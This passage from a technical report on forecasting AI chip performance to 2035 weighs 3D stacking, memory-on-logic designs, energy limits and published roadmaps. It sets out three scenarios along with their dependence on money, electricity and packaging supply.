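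The main risk is extrapolating from growth measured while stacking is being introduced. If accelerators went from one tier to two between 2031 and 2033, a forecaster looking at those two years would see growth of up to 41% a year and might extend it to 2040. Shorter number formats have already led to this kind of mistake. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) criticises "Huang's law", a popular account of GPU progress, for mixing 16-bit and 4-bit speeds, which nearly doubles the estimate of progress.

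### What published forecasts assumed

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* makes the opposite mistake by leaving out some one-off gains. Its model, based on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, predicts performance from transistor size and the number of cores. In the model, transistors stop shrinking at about 0.7 nanometres, with a median date of 2030, and designers reach the limit on making cores from fewer transistors at a median date of 2033. GPU performance levels off at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second. Epoch AI states that the model doesn't account for 3D designs.

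That ceiling applies to 32-bit arithmetic and excludes the matrix circuits that perform most AI computation. Rubin's matrix circuits already perform 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits. The forecast is therefore a poor guide to AI compute, although this figure doesn't contradict it.

The model also uses process node names as a stand-in for transistor size, which now looks like a weakness. According to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, imec expects a "0.7 nm" process in 2033 and a "0.3 nm" one by 2038. Neighbouring transistor gates would still be 42 nanometres apart on the first and 39 on the second. The names would therefore pass the model's physical limit while the transistors were still far from it.

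Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate a limit on energy instead. (CMOS is the standard way of building logic from n-type and p-type transistors.) They add the energy of switching transistors to that of charging wires:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

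They draw each quantity at random from a plausible range and combine the results. The central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, which they convert to about 207 times the H100's efficiency at 16 bits. The range within one standard deviation is about 40 to 1,000 times.

Stacking can affect this limit only by changing the wire length. Folding a circuit over two tiers shortens its wires by 29%, which is small compared with the 15-fold range of wire lengths that Ho and colleagues allow. Their estimate mainly covers wires inside the arithmetic unit, so it mostly leaves out the energy used to fetch data from memory, where stacking saves the most.

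The limit shouldn't matter before 2035. Rubin, at 1,800 watts, is about 130 times below it at 16 bits and 240 times below at 4 bits. Even if efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years, it would improve only tenfold in nine years.

The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), written by engineers from across the industry, includes stacking. Its *More Moore* report (2020) projected that the main dimensions of transistors and wires would stop shrinking around 2028. Manufacturers would then stack n-type and p-type transistors on top of each other, and after 2031 they would need to stack whole tiers of circuits to keep raising density.

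The roadmap's forecast also depends heavily on heat. If engineers solve the heat problem, the roadmap projects that the computing throughput of the general-purpose cores on a chip sized for a phone will rise 14-fold between 2020 and 2034, or 21% a year. If they don't, and power density has to stay constant, the average clock speed falls to 0.8 gigahertz and throughput rises only 3.8-fold, or 10% a year.

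The roadmap's near-term density forecast has held up. It projected that chip area would shrink by 20% per node before 2025, equivalent to 1.25 times the density, and TSMC's last two steps gave 1.3 and 1.15 times for a mixed chip. Its forecast of an average energy saving of 11% per node was too pessimistic, as TSMC has claimed 25 to 30% or more for each recent step.

The date for stacked transistor pairs (CFETs) has slipped:

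- IRDS expected them in 2028.
- SemiWiki later published a forecast of around 2029.
- 3D InCites' *3D Integration Themes Become a Reality at IEDM 2024* (2025) gave 2031, from imec's roadmap at the time.
- imec's 2026 roadmap has them as a candidate for 2033.

They were eight years away in 2020 and are seven years away now, so a forecaster should probably allow for further delay.

imec's roadmap also implies slow growth in density. Multiplying the gate pitch by the height of a standard cell gives a rough measure of the area a logic gate needs. It falls from 6,336 square nanometres on the 2 nm generation to 2,688 on the one due in 2035 or 2036. Density therefore rises 2.4-fold in about ten years, or 9% a year, compared with 20% a year for NVIDIA's accelerators between the A100 and Rubin. The later steps in this figure already rely on CFETs. A forecaster who starts from imec's densities and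 adds a bonus for stacked transistors would count the same gain twice, though bonding two finished dies would still be an extra gain.

Veedrac's *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* (2021) is more optimistic. According to Epoch AI's summary, it says density could still improve 20- to 100-fold, depending on whether 3D integration succeeds with little overhead for wiring and power. If 3D integration accounts for the whole difference between those figures, it would increase density fivefold. Current cooling allows a much smaller gain for processors running at full power.

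Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* looks at whole training runs rather than single chips. According to The Decoder, it found that advanced packaging and HBM limit chip production, but that manufacturers could still supply 100 million H100-equivalents for training by 2030, enough for a run of 9 × 10²⁹ operations. The study estimated that 1 to 5 gigawatts of power would be available for training at a single site, or 2 to 45 gigawatts across many sites.

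Better chips have since made those two limits more compatible. A hundred million actual H100s would draw 70 gigawatts. About 11 million Rubins would match their total 8-bit speed while drawing 20 gigawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers. Companies would still have to spread a run of that size over several sites.

### Three scenarios to 2035

The scenarios below start from Rubin in 2026 and cover nine years. They are calculations from the evidence in earlier sections plus a few guesses, with these assumptions in common:

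- **Process:** accelerators reach the 1 nm generation (A10), which imec expects in 2030 or 2031. Rubin came out two to three years after its process did, so the 2033 generation would probably be too late. TSMC's 1.15-fold gain from 3 nm to 2 nm and imec's later cell sizes together give 1.8 times the density.
- **Energy:** each of the three node steps cuts power by 25%. Nobody has published a figure for the last one.
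- **Everything else:** the chip's footprint, the clock speed of a single tier, and the shortest number format stay the same. Leakage is ignored.

In the first scenario, **stacking stalls**. Memory stays beside the processor, and memory bandwidth grows as fast as the processor's arithmetic throughput. That bandwidth growth seems achievable, since eight stacks at HBM5's planned speed would have 2.5 times Rubin's bandwidth. The price of an accelerator doesn't change.

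In the second, manufacturers stack **memory on logic** but not logic on logic. Decoding runs 1.3 to 2.5 times as fast as with HBM, the range from simulations by Mo and colleagues and Li and colleagues for large and moderate batches. It also uses 13 to 27% less energy, a range that combines the low end of Long and colleagues' results with the earlier calculation for Rubin. The accelerator costs 25% more, which is a guess.

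In the third, **memory and logic both have several tiers**, including two full tiers of arithmetic. At an unchanged clock, each arithmetic tier would produce about 100 W/cm². DRAM in the stack has to stay below 85 °C. If the average temperature is capped at 75 °C to leave ten degrees for hot spots, the earlier heat model allows 69 W/cm² per tier. Both tiers then have to run at about 85% of full speed. Together they do 1.7 times the work of one tier at full speed and use about 17% less energy per operation. The accelerator costs 50% more, which is another guess.

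| In 2035, relative to Rubin (yearly growth in brackets) | Stacking stalls | Memory on logic | Memory and logic in several tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic per chip | 1.8× (7%) | 1.8× (7%) | 3.0× (13%) |
| Decoding per chip | 1.8× (7%) | 2.3–4.4× (10–18%) | 3.9–4.4× (16–18%) |
| Arithmetic per dollar | 1.8× (7%) | 1.4× (4%) | 2.0× (8%) |
| Decoding per dollar | 1.8× (7%) | 1.8–3.5× (7–15%) | 2.6–3.0× (11–13%) |
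| Arithmetic per watt | 2.4× (10%) | 2.4× (10%) | 2.9× (13%) |
| Decoding per watt | 2.4× (10%) | 2.7–3.2× (12–14%) | 2.7–3.9× (12–16%) |

The figures for arithmetic capacity with stacked memory are optimistic because the circuits that serve the DRAM take up space on the processor. Mo and colleagues' design lost 27% of its arithmetic capacity this way.

The gain from the second tier of logic already relies on better transistors. On Rubin's process, each tier would produce 134 W/cm² instead of 100 at full speed, so it would have to slow down much more. A forecast in which stacking replaces shrinking, with no energy savings from new nodes, would therefore overestimate the gain from stacking.

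The second tier raises the low end of the decoding range more than the high end, because large batches can use the extra arithmetic capacity but small ones are still limited by memory speed.

None of the scenarios keeps up with past trends. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found that operations per second per dollar doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021, and every 2.95 years for the fastest GPUs of their time. Over nine years, those rates would give gains of 12-fold and 8-fold, compared with 1.4- to 2-fold for arithmetic in the table. The scenarios leave out some ways of closing the gap, such as lower profit margins and more specialised circuits. But a forecaster who extends the old trend to 2035 still needs to explain a further four- to ninefold gain by something other than stacking.

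Growth per chip also depends on what counts as a chip. TSMC's planned package for 2028 has room for about ten large compute dies, five times as many as Rubin. Filling it would raise the growth in arithmetic per chip in the first scenario from 1.8 times to 9 times without any logic stacking, but would do little to improve arithmetic per dollar or per watt.

### Money, electricity, packaging or memory

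Total compute is the supply of the scarcest input multiplied by the compute each unit of it provides. The next table compares the two stacking scenarios with the one in which stacking stalls. A value of 1.2× means 20% more total compute in 2035 from the same supply.

| What is scarce | Arithmetic, memory on logic | Arithmetic, several tiers | Decoding, memory on logic | Decoding, several tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
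| Money | 0.8× | 1.1× | 1.0–2.0× | 1.5–1.7× |
| Electricity | 1.0× | 1.2× | 1.1–1.4× | 1.1–1.7× |
| Packaging capacity | up to 1.4× | up to 2.4× | up to 1.8–3.5× | up to 3.1–3.5× |

If **money** is the limit, the result depends on the assumed prices. Two tiers of logic do 1.7 times the work of one, so they give more arithmetic per dollar only if the accelerator costs less than 1.7 times as much.

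The supply of electricity limits AI companies more than its price does. Ho and colleagues calculate that the electricity to run an H100 for five years costs about $3,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a tenth of what the chip sold for in 2023. Under the same assumptions, a Rubin would use about $8,000 of electricity. But a company that can't get a larger grid connection can grow only by doing more work per watt, and stacking helps least with that.

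Stacking helps most when packaging is scarce, because a second tier of logic uses more wafers but hardly any more packaging area. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its 3 to 5 nm logic wafers. Adding a second tier to every accelerator would raise the four companies' share of those wafers to about 24%, and they would have to outbid makers of phones and other chips for the extra wafers.

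Stacking memory on the processor would also free the space that HBM takes up. In TSMC's 2028 package, ten compute dies occupy at most ten of the 14 reticle-sized areas. Filling the rest with compute dies would allow up to 1.4 times as many, which is the basis for the "up to" figures in the table. Many designs would still keep some HBM for its capacity.

Packaging may not stay scarce until 2035. According to Epoch AI's figures, CoWoS capacity grew nearly fivefold in two years, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Stacking would also need bonding machines, but the number is achievable. Five million accelerators a year, each with two logic dies and four DRAM layers on each die, would need 40 million bonds. At the slow pace of 100 dies an hour assumed earlier, that would take fewer than 60 machines, and Besi's customers had ordered more than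 215 by September.

How much memory bandwidth stacking can add depends on whether gigabytes or wafers are scarce. Li and colleagues' stacked design reads 200 gigabytes per second for every gigabyte it holds, while an accelerator with 288 gigabytes of HBM and Rubin's bandwidth reads 67 per gigabyte. A fixed number of gigabytes could therefore supply three times as much bandwidth. But fast DRAM stores less per square millimetre, and if it needs more than three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as HBM, the advantage disappears. Epoch AI reports that HBM prices rose sharply in early 2026 because demand exceeded supply, so the extra wafer area could become the main objection to putting custom DRAM on every processor.

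For now, growth in these supplies matters far more than stacking does. Epoch AI found that the power needs and hardware costs of leading AI supercomputers were doubling every year. The record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A difference of a few per cent a year between scenarios is small compared with that growth, but it would matter much more if spending levelled off. With a constant budget, arithmetic would grow only 4 to 8% a year in these scenarios, plus any gains from lower margins and better designs.

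### Counting more than operations

In the memory-on-logic scenario, stacking could let chips decode up to 2.5 times as fast, but a forecast in FLOP/s would show no benefit. If money were scarce, the forecast would show a loss, because each accelerator costs more. The gap between Epoch AI's index for running AI agents and 8-bit computing power shows that FLOP/s is also an incomplete measure of today's chips.

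How much work a given set of chips can do also depends on the requests. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the chips available at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second with a model like Kimi K2.6, a 40-fold range that depends on context length. A forecaster who converts FLOP/s to tokens at a fixed rate can therefore make an error larger than the difference between any two of the scenarios.

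To forecast inference (running finished models), forecasters should track arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and links between processors separately, then work out which limits the expected workload. They should treat stacked memory as a one-time gain in bandwidth from a specified date, usually with a loss of capacity. For training, they can mostly keep using FLOP/s. They should not convert bandwidth into "effective FLOP/s" and add it to the training total, because a chip that decodes 2.5 times as fast may train no faster.
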